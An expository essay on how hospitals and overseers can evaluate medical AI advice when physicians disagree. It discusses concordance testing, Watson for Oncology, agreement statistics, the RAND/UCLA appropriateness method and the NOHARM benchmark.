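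### Beliefs about what works

Doctors with the same facts and similar skill may still expect different results from a treatment. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked how far such beliefs explain why spending per person varies almost twofold between regions in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

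The researchers used vignettes, short written cases that let every doctor judge the same patient. Two of the patients, aged 75 and 85, had the most severe class of heart failure and were already on the best available drugs. Each had up to a 50% chance of dying within a year. Guidelines called for a conversation about palliative care, which aims at comfort, and advised against implanting a defibrillator at this stage of the disease. Yet 62% of cardiologists said they would recommend a defibrillator for the 75-year-old at least most of the time.

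Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they would usually recommend at least one intensive treatment for both patients, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care with both. Primary care doctors saw only the older patient, so the researchers classified them on that case alone. In the main sample of 985 doctors, 24% were cowboys, 37% were comforters, and about 8% were both.

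The researchers then compared these answers with Medicare spending in 74 regions. The shares of cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the regional variation in spending over patients' last two years of life. Adding how often doctors would schedule follow-up visits raised that to about 60%. Spending was about 12% higher where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points higher. Patients' preferences, measured in a separate survey, explained little more of the variation.

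Cowboys might be more skilled, so that their patients gain more from intensive treatment. To check this, the researchers looked at 560,392 heart attack patients and found that those in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive a year. They estimated that if no doctors were cowboys, and all were comforters and followed the guidelines on follow-up visits, spending would fall by 35% at the end of life, by 12% after heart attacks, and by up to 12% across Medicare as a whole.

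The weakest step is inferring the doctors' beliefs from their survey answers. The researchers treated as belief whatever remained after they had accounted for pay, type of practice, pressure from colleagues and other factors in the survey. Anything the survey missed, including the doctors' values, therefore counts as belief. A cardiologist may know that a defibrillator is unlikely to help and still feel that a doctor should try everything. More trials would not change that cardiologist's mind, though they might change the mind of a colleague who expects the device to work.

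The regional comparison has problems too. The researchers had answers from only about 13 doctors and 20 patients per region on average, and they acknowledge that they may have measured patients' preferences less accurately than doctors' views. Sheiner (2014), in *Why the Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending Cannot Tell Us Much*, attributes most of the variation to socioeconomic conditions that affect how much care people need and to interactions between Medicare and the rest of the health system. Doctors in sicker regions might then recommend more care out of habit, because their patients usually need it. Cutler and colleagues reply that doctors in the poorest regions did not recommend earlier follow-up visits, and that poverty does not make a defibrillator suitable for someone with such severe heart failure.

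The estimates also changed as the work developed. *NBER's Regional Variation in Health Care (2014)*, a summary of an earlier version, gives 36% for end-of-life spending, almost the same as the final figure, but 17% for total spending.

In studies of people who move between regions, patients account for more of the variation in care. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, attribute 40% to 50% of the variation in Medicare patients' use of care to the patients' own health and preferences. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, followed doctors who moved as well as patients, and attributed at least a third of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to doctors. About two-fifths of the doctors' share came from regional differences in the mix of specialties, which has little to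 do with beliefs. In cardiology, doctors explained little of the difference. These studies cover all care, not end-of-life care specifically, so they do not refute the 35% estimate, but they are a reason to doubt that beliefs alone account for that much.

An overseer can measure beliefs more directly by asking experts what they expect to happen. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked neurosurgeons about the chance of functional recovery within six months of a severe brain injury. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and optimistic surgeons were more inclined to operate. Evidence ought to reduce this disagreement, but when other surgeons received an evidence-based prognosis, the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 10% to 50%.

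### Values and tolerance for risk

Experts sometimes differ even when they expect the same results. In another study in the same review, some critical care doctors ordered many treatments and others ordered few, regardless of how much they expected the patient to gain. These doctors may differ in how much risk they accept, or in how strongly they feel they must act.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tried to infer doctors' values from their choices. They had a language model draft dilemmas from published clinical cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and kept 50, about half of them after editing. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or letting him go. Every option had a score on four values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding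 harm, and fairness. An option scored +1 if it promoted a value, −1 if it violated it, and 0 if it did neither. The researchers then fitted this model to the choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of (weight × difference in score between the options)

The weights show which values best account for someone's choices. A doctor who often lets patients refuse useful treatment will get a high weight for autonomy.

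The 25 physicians agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (kappa 0.24), and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. As a group, they gave more weight to autonomy than to fairness or avoiding harm, but only 11 of them had individual weights that were measurably unequal. Other physicians rescored the options and agreed with one another on just 59% of the scores, so the labels used to calculate the weights are open to dispute. Each of the 25 also saw each dilemma only once, so some of the apparent differences in values could be random inconsistency.

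The researchers gave 12 AI models the same dilemmas ten times each. The models usually gave the same answer every time, even when physicians were sharply divided. An overseer therefore cannot use an AI's consistency as a sign that experts would agree.

When experts disagree because of their values, the overseer should ask the person affected what they would prefer. The sepsis patient is too ill to answer, but his family may know whether he would accept a higher risk of lasting disability for a better chance of survival. Their answer may not end the disagreement. The physicians given the dilemmas were told what the patient or family wanted and still disagreed, partly because they differed over how much those wishes should count.

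Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found similar disagreements about the safety of AI. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including likelihood of harm, empathy, and clarity about the AI's limits. Although they had practised together for 90 minutes, their scores had poor reliability for every quality, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30.

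The paper stresses that the psychiatrists differed most over suicide and self-harm. Scores differed from the average by 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The figure for hallucinations was also 0.60. These gaps between topics are small on a five-point scale, but the psychiatrists clearly did not agree more when the topic was dangerous.

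In interviews, the experts described different clinical philosophies. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B also cared whether it would lead a person to seek help, because a safe but cold response might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and the many things an AI cannot know about a user. These views help explain why the experts disagreed most about how clear responses were about the AI's limits. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2 for this quality. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4.

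Some of the evidence that each expert has a coherent philosophy is less clear. The paper takes C's high harm scores to mean that C considered the responses more dangerous than the other experts did, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. But it also says every scale runs from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, which would mean C considered them less dangerous than the others did.

Three psychiatrists are also a very small sample. The researchers later polled more than 100 others at a conference, and *Stanford's Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the original three were unusual, although the article gives no exact figures. If experts disagree because their values differ, adding raters will measure the split more precisely but will not remove it, and an average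 score may match nobody's view.

### Reconciling HealthBench with the psychiatrists' study

Who grades a response seems hardly to matter in HealthBench, but it matters a great deal among the psychiatrists. Both results can hold because the tasks were so different. HealthBench physicians decided whether a response met one written criterion that other physicians had already agreed was worth applying, which left less room for differences in clinical philosophy. The psychiatrists had to judge broad qualities on a five-point scale. If Jafari and colleagues had asked whether each response stated that it came from an AI, A and C would probably have agreed nearly every time, while still disagreeing about whether it should.

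The number of raters matters too. Jafari and colleagues used a panel of three, so one strict rater makes up a third of it, whereas one strict grader among 186 physicians barely affects the total. They also deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. Their study therefore shows that deep differences between experts exist, but not how common they are.

The 2.4% in HealthBench also covers only differences in overall strictness. A physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone may look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians who treat particular criteria differently, those differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% first attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8% of all the variation. This is more than three times the share for overall strictness. Differences in philosophy that appear only in certain cases would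 fall within the 81.8%, along with random inconsistency, and the two cannot be separated with these data.

The hospital can separate these causes of disagreement in its own study, because its doctors see some of the sepsis cases twice. Suppose one doctor repeatedly gives extra fluid to patients with weak kidneys. The hospital can ask her what she expects the fluid to do, and whether she would still choose that dose if she shared her colleagues' expectations. If she would change the dose, the disagreement is about evidence. Otherwise, she may fear kidney failure more than fluid in the lungs, and the patient or his family should have a say in which risk to take.

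## What agreement with experts shows about an AI

The hospital now has ten doctors' doses for each of its 100 sepsis cases. It can give the AI the same cases and count how often the AI's doses match the doctors'. This is a concordance test, the most common way to check an AI's advice. *Concordance* is the share of cases in which the advice matches that of a reference expert or panel. The test is quick and easy to run because patients' records often already contain the experts' answers, and nobody has to wait to see how the patients fare.

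The hospital has to decide what counts as a match. The AI will score higher if the hospital accepts any dose within half a litre of the doctors' median than if it accepts only doses within a quarter of a litre, even though the advice is the same.

A high score still shows that local doctors would recognise most of the advice as the sort of thing they do themselves. It also shows that the AI doesn't make gross errors very often, because a tenfold overdose or a drug for the wrong disease would count as a mismatch. But even if none of the 100 cases contains a gross error, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Somebody also has to read the mismatches, because a lethal one lowers the score no more than a choice between two equally good drugs.

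### Why a better AI can score lower

Suppose every question has a right answer, either yes or no. The AI is right with probability *a* and the reference with probability *r*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the reference is wrong. The two agree when both are right, which has probability *ar*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Therefore:

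agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

If the reference is right 80% of the time, different AIs would score as follows:

| AI | Right answers | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |
| As accurate as the reference, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| More accurate, with independent errors | 95% | 77% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |

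An overseer who ranked these AIs by concordance would choose the copy, although two of the others are better. An AI whose errors are independent of the reference's errors can score at most 80% here. A score of 95% would mean either that the reference is better than the overseer thought or that the AI makes the same mistakes as the reference. Shared mistakes are likely when developers have trained the AI on experts' past decisions.

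Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 2*r* − 1 points of agreement, where *r* is the proportion of cases in which the reference is right. The gain is 0.6 points when the reference is right 80% of the time, and zero when it is right half the time. If the reference is usually wrong, as many surgeons were about keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis, a more accurate AI gets a lower agreement score.

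Using the formula to infer the AI's accuracy from its agreement with the reference is also risky. At 77% agreement, the AI's accuracy would be 98% if the reference is right 78% of the time, 95% if it is right 80% of the time, and 89% if it is right 85% of the time. Without ground truth, the overseer doesn't know how often the reference is right.

Even if the AI's errors are not independent of the reference's, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions can differ from the reference's by no more than the share of questions on which they disagree. An AI that agrees with a panel 93% of the time is at most 7 percentage points more or less accurate than the panel. High agreement therefore shows that an AI is about as accurate as its reference, but it does not show how accurate the reference is.

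### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was close to the copying AI in the table, except that hospitals often compared it with doctors other than the ones it copied. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT carried by Scientific American, reports that the recommendations came entirely from that hospital's doctors. Watson did not learn from whether patients lived or died. Reporters watched three of the doctors decide what Watson should advise for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, a situation with little evidence to guide treatment.

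Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared its advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the tumour board, a panel of specialists, at the Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India. The paper reported 93% concordance.

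Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, analysed that figure. Watson's recommended treatment matched the board's choice in only 46% of cases. Also counting cases in which the board's choice appeared under "for consideration" raised this to 73%, but a long enough list of alternatives would nearly always contain the board's choice. Because treatments had changed since some of its decisions, the board then reconsidered the cases of disagreement, and concordance rose to 93%. This second review was blinded, which guards against doctors deferring to Watson. But the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed with Watson, so the review could not have lowered concordance.

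In other studies, too, the level of agreement depends on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine of them and found concordance of 81.5% when treatments Watson listed as "for consideration" counted as a match and 52.7% when they did not. For 166 of the 1,738 patients with a full breakdown, or about 10%, the doctors had chosen a treatment that Watson listed as "not recommended". An overseer should start with those patients, because either the hospital was giving treatments with a serious drawback or Watson was wrong to reject them.

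Concordance was much lower in some countries. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision‑support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a test of Watson on 31 virtual patients by oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. About a third of the advice matched Danish best practice, a third was similar and a third was completely different. The Danish doctors objected that Watson relied on American studies that they would have discarded, and one called a third of the advice "seriously flawed". That doctor may have been right, but the test could show only that the advice differed from Danish practice. The hospital decided not to buy the system.

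*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) examines why Watson's first choice of treatment differed from the doctors' for 38 of 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. In 19 of the 38 cases, the doctors preferred S-1, a chemotherapy that is common in Korea. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug because their insurance did not cover it. Few of these differences help an overseer assess Watson's medical judgment. The paper is also unclear about whether the doctors saw Watson's options before deciding. If they did, that could have raised agreement.

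Results differed even for the same type of cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement in 250 patients in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 67% in 175 patients. Different patients and software versions may explain part of the gap. A buyer could not assume that a figure from one hospital would apply to its own.

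Meanwhile, IBM had evidence of more serious problems. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes company presentations from mid-2017. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test, not advice for a real patient, and the documents mention no harm to patients. In a concordance study, such advice would have been one mismatch among hundreds.

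Andrew Norden, the IBM oncologist who gave the presentations, blamed the training, in which one or two doctors for each type of cancer had worked from invented cases. He also said that the design of IBM's concordance studies made negative findings unlikely. He was himself an author of the Manipal study.

Even perfect agreement between Watson and a tumour board would have had limited value. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that if Watson recommended the same inferior treatment that the board chose, the agreement would give the doctors a false sense of security and encourage the developers to think that the system worked. If both picked the best treatment, the board would have learned nothing new. Watson might still have helped hospitals with few specialists, as Somashekhar and colleagues suggested, but Coiera objected that nobody had shown how its advice changed doctors' decisions or patients'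 outcomes.

### Errors in the experts' answers

When an AI and an expert disagree, graders usually assume that the expert is right. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that this assumption can be wrong even for well-defined calculations. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and nearly all the answers were numbers that were hard to guess.

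OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems set by physicists. When the researchers consulted those physicists, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If five of the original solutions had been wrong, Astra would have scored 44 when graded against the uncorrected answer key.

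Like the Manipal board, the physicists re-examined apparent failures, which could only raise the score. This matters much less here because two independent calculations that go wrong will almost never produce the same long number. The second term of the agreement formula is therefore close to zero, and a match is strong evidence that both answers are right. However, some of the physicists had used AI tools, which could have led to shared errors. The physicists could also settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, whereas the tumour board could only give its opinion again.

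The sepsis hospital should have doctors review both the mismatches and a sample of the matches, without knowing which doses came from the AI. They might find that a colleague had misread a record, or that the AI had missed a weak heart. If the doctors had the facts right but still disagreed, the review won't reveal the correct dose.

### Scoring agreed and disputed cases separately

An average score can also hide how an AI performs on the cases where experts are a good guide. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (2026), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues recommend grouping cases by how far the experts agreed and scoring each group separately. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for 12 findings, and took the majority verdict as correct. They compared AI models with three other radiologists using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a reader misses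 findings or reports absent ones.

For enlarged hearts, Google's Gemini 3 seemed nearly as good as the radiologists overall, scoring 0.66 against their 0.68. But it scored 0.35 lower than they did on cases where the five reference radiologists had all agreed. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, the radiologists scored 0.98 on unanimous cases, more than 0.22 above both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On cases where the reference panel had split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72, slightly below the models.

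Even an expert is unlikely to score well on such divided cases. If three out of five experts give the majority answer, another expert has about a 60% chance of matching it, and a coin flip has a 50% chance. The expert's chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such cases is about 1 in 60,000. If nine out of ten experts give the majority answer, the chance of matching at least 80 rises to 99%.

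Separate scores help only if experts who agree are usually right. If five radiologists share a mistake, an AI that avoids it will lose marks on precisely the cases that this method trusts most. Still, if the AI's doses were far from those of all ten sepsis doctors in cases where the ten nearly agreed, the hospital should take that as a serious warning. A low score on the cases that divided them would say very little about the AI. (For those, the hospital could ask which doses are dangerous, or look at what happened to patients.)

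### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With three judges, an overseer can sometimes estimate how accurate each one is from agreement alone. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and all their errors are independent. By the formula, the doctors agree with each other 68% of the time, and each agrees with the AI 77% of the time. To work backwards from these percentages, the overseer can write each judge's accuracy as an edge over guessing, *e* = 2*a* − 1. A coin has an edge of 0 and a perfect judge has an edge of 1. The agreement formula then becomes:

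2 × agreement − 1 = *e*₁ × *e*₂

Three pairs of judges give three equations with three unknowns. Solving them for the AI gives:

(AI's edge)² = (0.54 × 0.54) ÷ 0.36 = 0.81

The AI's edge is 0.9, so its accuracy is 95%. The AI agrees with each doctor more often than the doctors agree with each other, so if the errors of all three are independent, it is right more often than either doctor. The same percentages would also fit three judges who are usually wrong, so the overseer has to assume that most of them do better than chance.

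The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It starts by guessing the right answers, for example by majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges are enough if they assess two groups of patients and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. Each group supplies three independent numbers: how often both judges say yes, how often both say no, and how often only the first says yes. These six numbers are enough to estimate six unknowns: how common the disease is in each group, how often each judge detects it, and how often each correctly rules it out. The method assumes that each judge is equally accurate in both groups,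 which may be false if one group has more advanced and obvious disease.

Both methods, in their standard form, also assume that judges' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, but doctors who trained together may well share mistakes. Suppose the two doctors in the example are still right 80% of the time but now agree with each other 90% of the time, because they are often wrong about the same patients. Each still agrees with the AI 77% of the time. The same calculation now puts the doctors' accuracy at about 95% and the AI's at about 80%, the reverse of their true accuracies. The overseer could not detect this error from the three agreement percentages alone.

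The methods also work only when there is a true answer to estimate. If doctors choose different doses because they weigh the risks differently, a statistical model may treat the minority's choices as errors.

An AI's consistency can be another clue to whether its advice is correct. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists spend more than 130 hours working out what American guidelines advised for 121 patients with lung cancer. The researchers did not use the treatments patients had received, because those also reflected patients' preferences and which drugs were available. They then built a classifier that drew on how often AI models agreed with themselves and with one another. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, it rated the correct one higher about 80% of the time. That could help a hospital decide which advice to check first. However, the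 classifier was trained on some of the oncologists' answers, and "correct" meant only that the advice followed the guidelines.

### Logical bounds

An overseer can draw some conclusions without assuming that judges' errors are independent. If two judges differ on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 20, so at least one judge has made 10 or more errors. The overseer can't tell which one, but knows that they are not both more than 90% accurate. If they agree on all 100, the overseer can't rule out any level of accuracy, because both could be right every time or wrong every time.

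Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm. The overseer sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet that minimum. In one example, the two judges were GPT-4 and a group of humans who gave a joint verdict, and they compared 25 pairs of AI responses. The humans preferred the first model in 5 pairs and the second in 10, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first in 4 pairs and the second in 18, and called 3 ties.

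The two judges cannot both have been right about more than two-thirds of each kind of pair. If they had been, at most 5 pairs could truly favour the first model, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. By the same reasoning, at most 14 could favour the second model and at most 4 could be ties. That makes at most 23 pairs, but there were 25. Corrada-Emmanuel puts the limit lower, at about 46%, but the published counts are consistent with both judges reaching two-thirds (about 67%) on all three kinds.

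The bound is safe but loose. GPT-4 was right about only 14% of the ties when judged against human experts' verdicts, far lower than the counts alone could prove. The reasoning also requires each question to have a single right answer. If a sepsis doctor would give one litre of fluid and the AI recommends two, both doses may be acceptable, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong.

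## Setting safety limits when experts disagree on the best choice

Half the hospital's doctors would give the sepsis patient one litre of fluid and the other half would give three, but nearly all of them would object to fifteen. Experts who disagree about the best action may still agree about which actions are dangerous. An overseer can turn that agreement into a *safety limit*, a stated condition under which an action counts as dangerous. The hospital could then check the AI's doses against the limits without knowing the right dose. It would need limits on too little treatment as well as too much, because a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed can die without treatment.

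Doctors may disagree about the limits too. If one says that more than four litres would endanger this patient and another says eight, they disagree about whether six is safe. When judging AI advice, HealthBench physicians disagreed more about emergency referrals than about most things, and the three psychiatrists agreed no more about suicidal thoughts than about ADHD. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert clinicians also struggled to agree on whether AI health advice was even acceptable.

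All these experts were judging whole written answers, which can be wrong in many ways. They might agree more about whether to give a particular drug to a particular kind of patient. In a method from the 1980s, experts judge specific questions like this one.

### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients did not need, or failed to perform ones that they did. Randomised trials rarely cover all the kinds of patients doctors see, so the researchers combined the published evidence with the judgments of an *appropriateness panel*, a group of experts who separately rate whether each option's benefits exceed its harms and do not have to agree. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains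 how to run such a panel.

The work starts with a review of the evidence, so that all the experts know the same studies. Reviewers include weaker studies where good trials are missing. A review started from scratch takes at least six months of work.

Meanwhile, doctors who know the procedure write a list of scenarios that describe patients by their symptoms, history and test results. Each patient should fit only one scenario, and patients within a scenario should be similar enough that one answer suits them all. One scenario for heart surgery describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drugs, disease in two coronary arteries, a moderately weak heart, a clearly abnormal stress test and low or moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to over 3,000, and Fitch and colleagues consider more than 2,000 difficult to manage.

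Each expert then rates the procedure from 1 to 9 for every scenario, without considering cost. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means either that the two are about equal or that the expert cannot tell.

They do the first round alone at home. For the second, they meet for a day or two, compare their ratings with the group's, discuss the disputed scenarios, and rate everything again individually. The moderator does not push for consensus. The meeting is meant to clear up disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding, while any real disagreement about medicine should remain.

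A median rating of 1 to 3 makes the procedure "inappropriate" for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain", and 7 to 9 makes it "appropriate". But if the experts disagree, the class is "uncertain" whatever the median. Researchers have defined disagreement in several ways. *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes* defines a panel of nine as disagreeing if at least three members give ratings of 1 to 3 and at least three give ratings of 7 to 9, and as agreeing if at most two ratings fall outside the three-point range containing the median.

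Suppose the hospital asks nine specialists about the sepsis patient:

| Action | Ratings, lowest to highest | Median | Rated 1–3 | Rated 7–9 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another litre of fluid, first round | 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Uncertain |
| Another litre of fluid, second round | 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 | Appropriate |
| Ten times the usual vasopressor dose | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Inappropriate |

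At first the panel disagrees about the fluid. During the meeting, two of the sceptics realise they overlooked a scan showing the patient's heart pumps well, and raise their ratings from 2 to 6 and from 3 to 7. The extra litre is now rated appropriate, even though four of the nine ratings are still below 7. Under the rule above, the panel no longer disagrees, but it has not reached agreement.

The hospital can base a safety limit only on the overdose. Even an "inappropriate" rating may not justify one, because a median of 3 can mean that the harms only modestly exceed the benefits. Limits should be based on ratings close to 1.

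The "uncertain" class also mixes very different situations. An action falls into it if all nine specialists rate it 5, or if three rate it 1, three rate it 5 and three rate it 9. In the second case, a third of the specialists think the action is seriously harmful, and an overseer who sees only the class will miss this.

To set limits on doing too little, the experts rate the appropriate procedures again for necessity. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the expected benefit is not small.

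Early RAND studies found that, contrary to expectations, regions with many procedures did not have a larger share of inappropriate ones. Doctors in the United Kingdom performed a seventh as many heart procedures as American doctors. Even so, Robert Brook, who first saw the need for the method, told a US Senate committee in 1999 that a British study had found gross overuse as well as gross underuse. How often doctors do something is therefore a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

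### How far separate panels agree

A limit is not much use if another panel would have set a different one. Fitch and colleagues cite an American study that compared randomly selected panels, three for hysterectomy and three for procedures that restore blood flow to the heart. The hysterectomy panels, which had much weaker evidence to draw on, agreed with one another less. Panels' judgments are thus least reproducible where trials are scarce, which is where overseers most need them.

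Panels can also differ by chance. If three-quarters of all specialists would rate an action from 1 to 3 and the rest would rate it from 7 to 9, a random panel of nine will call it inappropriate about 60% of the time and uncertain about 40% of the time. Two such panels will put it in the same class only 52% of the time. If 95% of specialists would rate it from 1 to 3, 99% of panels will call it inappropriate. One panel is enough for actions that almost every specialist would reject, but the hospital should take borderline actions to a second panel.

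### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted the RAND/UCLA scale to test AI advice. They started from written questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. In 2026 they released a larger version with 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases plus ten variants of each.

Eight AI models suggested what a doctor might do in each case, to provide a wide range of good and bad options. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, separately rated each one, which produced 12,747 ratings. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 meant that taking the action could cause those same levels of harm. An AI grader then compared each model's written plan with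 the rated options. The grader agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She had turned blue and her blood pressure had become unstable, but she wanted the next dose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by then an old model, advised cautiously trying again with protective drugs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

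Following the advice of 20 general-purpose models and four specialised medical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions. If that proportion also holds for the worst model, it left out a critical action in roughly half of the cases that needed one.

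Some of these omissions are less serious than they sound. The grader often counted an action as missing when the AI implied it but did not state it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The rates show what could happen if doctors treated the advice as a complete plan. But style does not fully explain the models' difficulties, because all of them did worse on the variants, in which the researchers had changed details that should not affect the advice.

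The main score is a version of F1, the measure used for the chest X-rays. It combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommends:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Severe errors get 24 times the weight of mild ones, and moderate errors get 8 times. If a case has one appropriate action in each category, a plan that includes only the most important action has a recall of 24 ÷ 33, or 73%, compared with 27% for a plan that includes only the other two.

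An AI can raise its recall by recommending more. Wu and colleagues found that a penalty for long answers hardly changed the ranking, but they had told the raters to ignore cost. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that over 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by AI models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. A hospital that uses NOHARM should therefore count unnecessary tests separately.

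### Results for physicians and for teams of models

Wu and colleagues also asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. They scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems did alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's. Physicians too may have taken follow-up for granted and not written it down, which may explain part of the gap.

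AI models can also check each other. The researchers had models revise their own answers, revise another model's answer, or combine several answers into one. Answers reviewed by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-reviewed answers, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes. The choice of final reviewer mattered more. A strong final reviewer improved the advice, while a badly chosen team could make it worse. An overseer can use this as a low-effort extra check, but it won't catch a mistake that all the models share.

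### How NOHARM selected its cases and severe harms

Three physicians picked 149 candidate cases with enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then reviewed them, and a case could stay only if all of its reviewers approved both the case and the recommended answer. The final test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

The rule is understandable because a test needs an answer key, but it removes cases in which specialists disagree about what to do. Those cases would show whether such specialists still agree about what is dangerous. NOHARM's headline figure for agreement among raters has the same weakness because it leaves out options rated as uncertain. For options rated as appropriate or inappropriate, Wu and colleagues report 95.5% "concordance", meaning that all three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7 to 9.

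The sepsis hospital can run a better test with cases on which it already knows doctors disagree. It could show its doctors a range of doses for each patient, from none to far too much, and ask them to choose the best one and mark every dose they consider dangerous. If doctors who choose one litre and doctors who choose three mark the same doses as dangerous, the hospital can use those doses to set its safety limits.

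NOHARM also counted harm as severe only if all three raters did. Otherwise the harm dropped to a lower category, usually moderate. The choice of rule makes a large difference, as the following probabilities for three randomly chosen physicians show:

| Physicians who would call an error severe | All three do | At least two do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
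| 20% | 1% | 10% | 49% |

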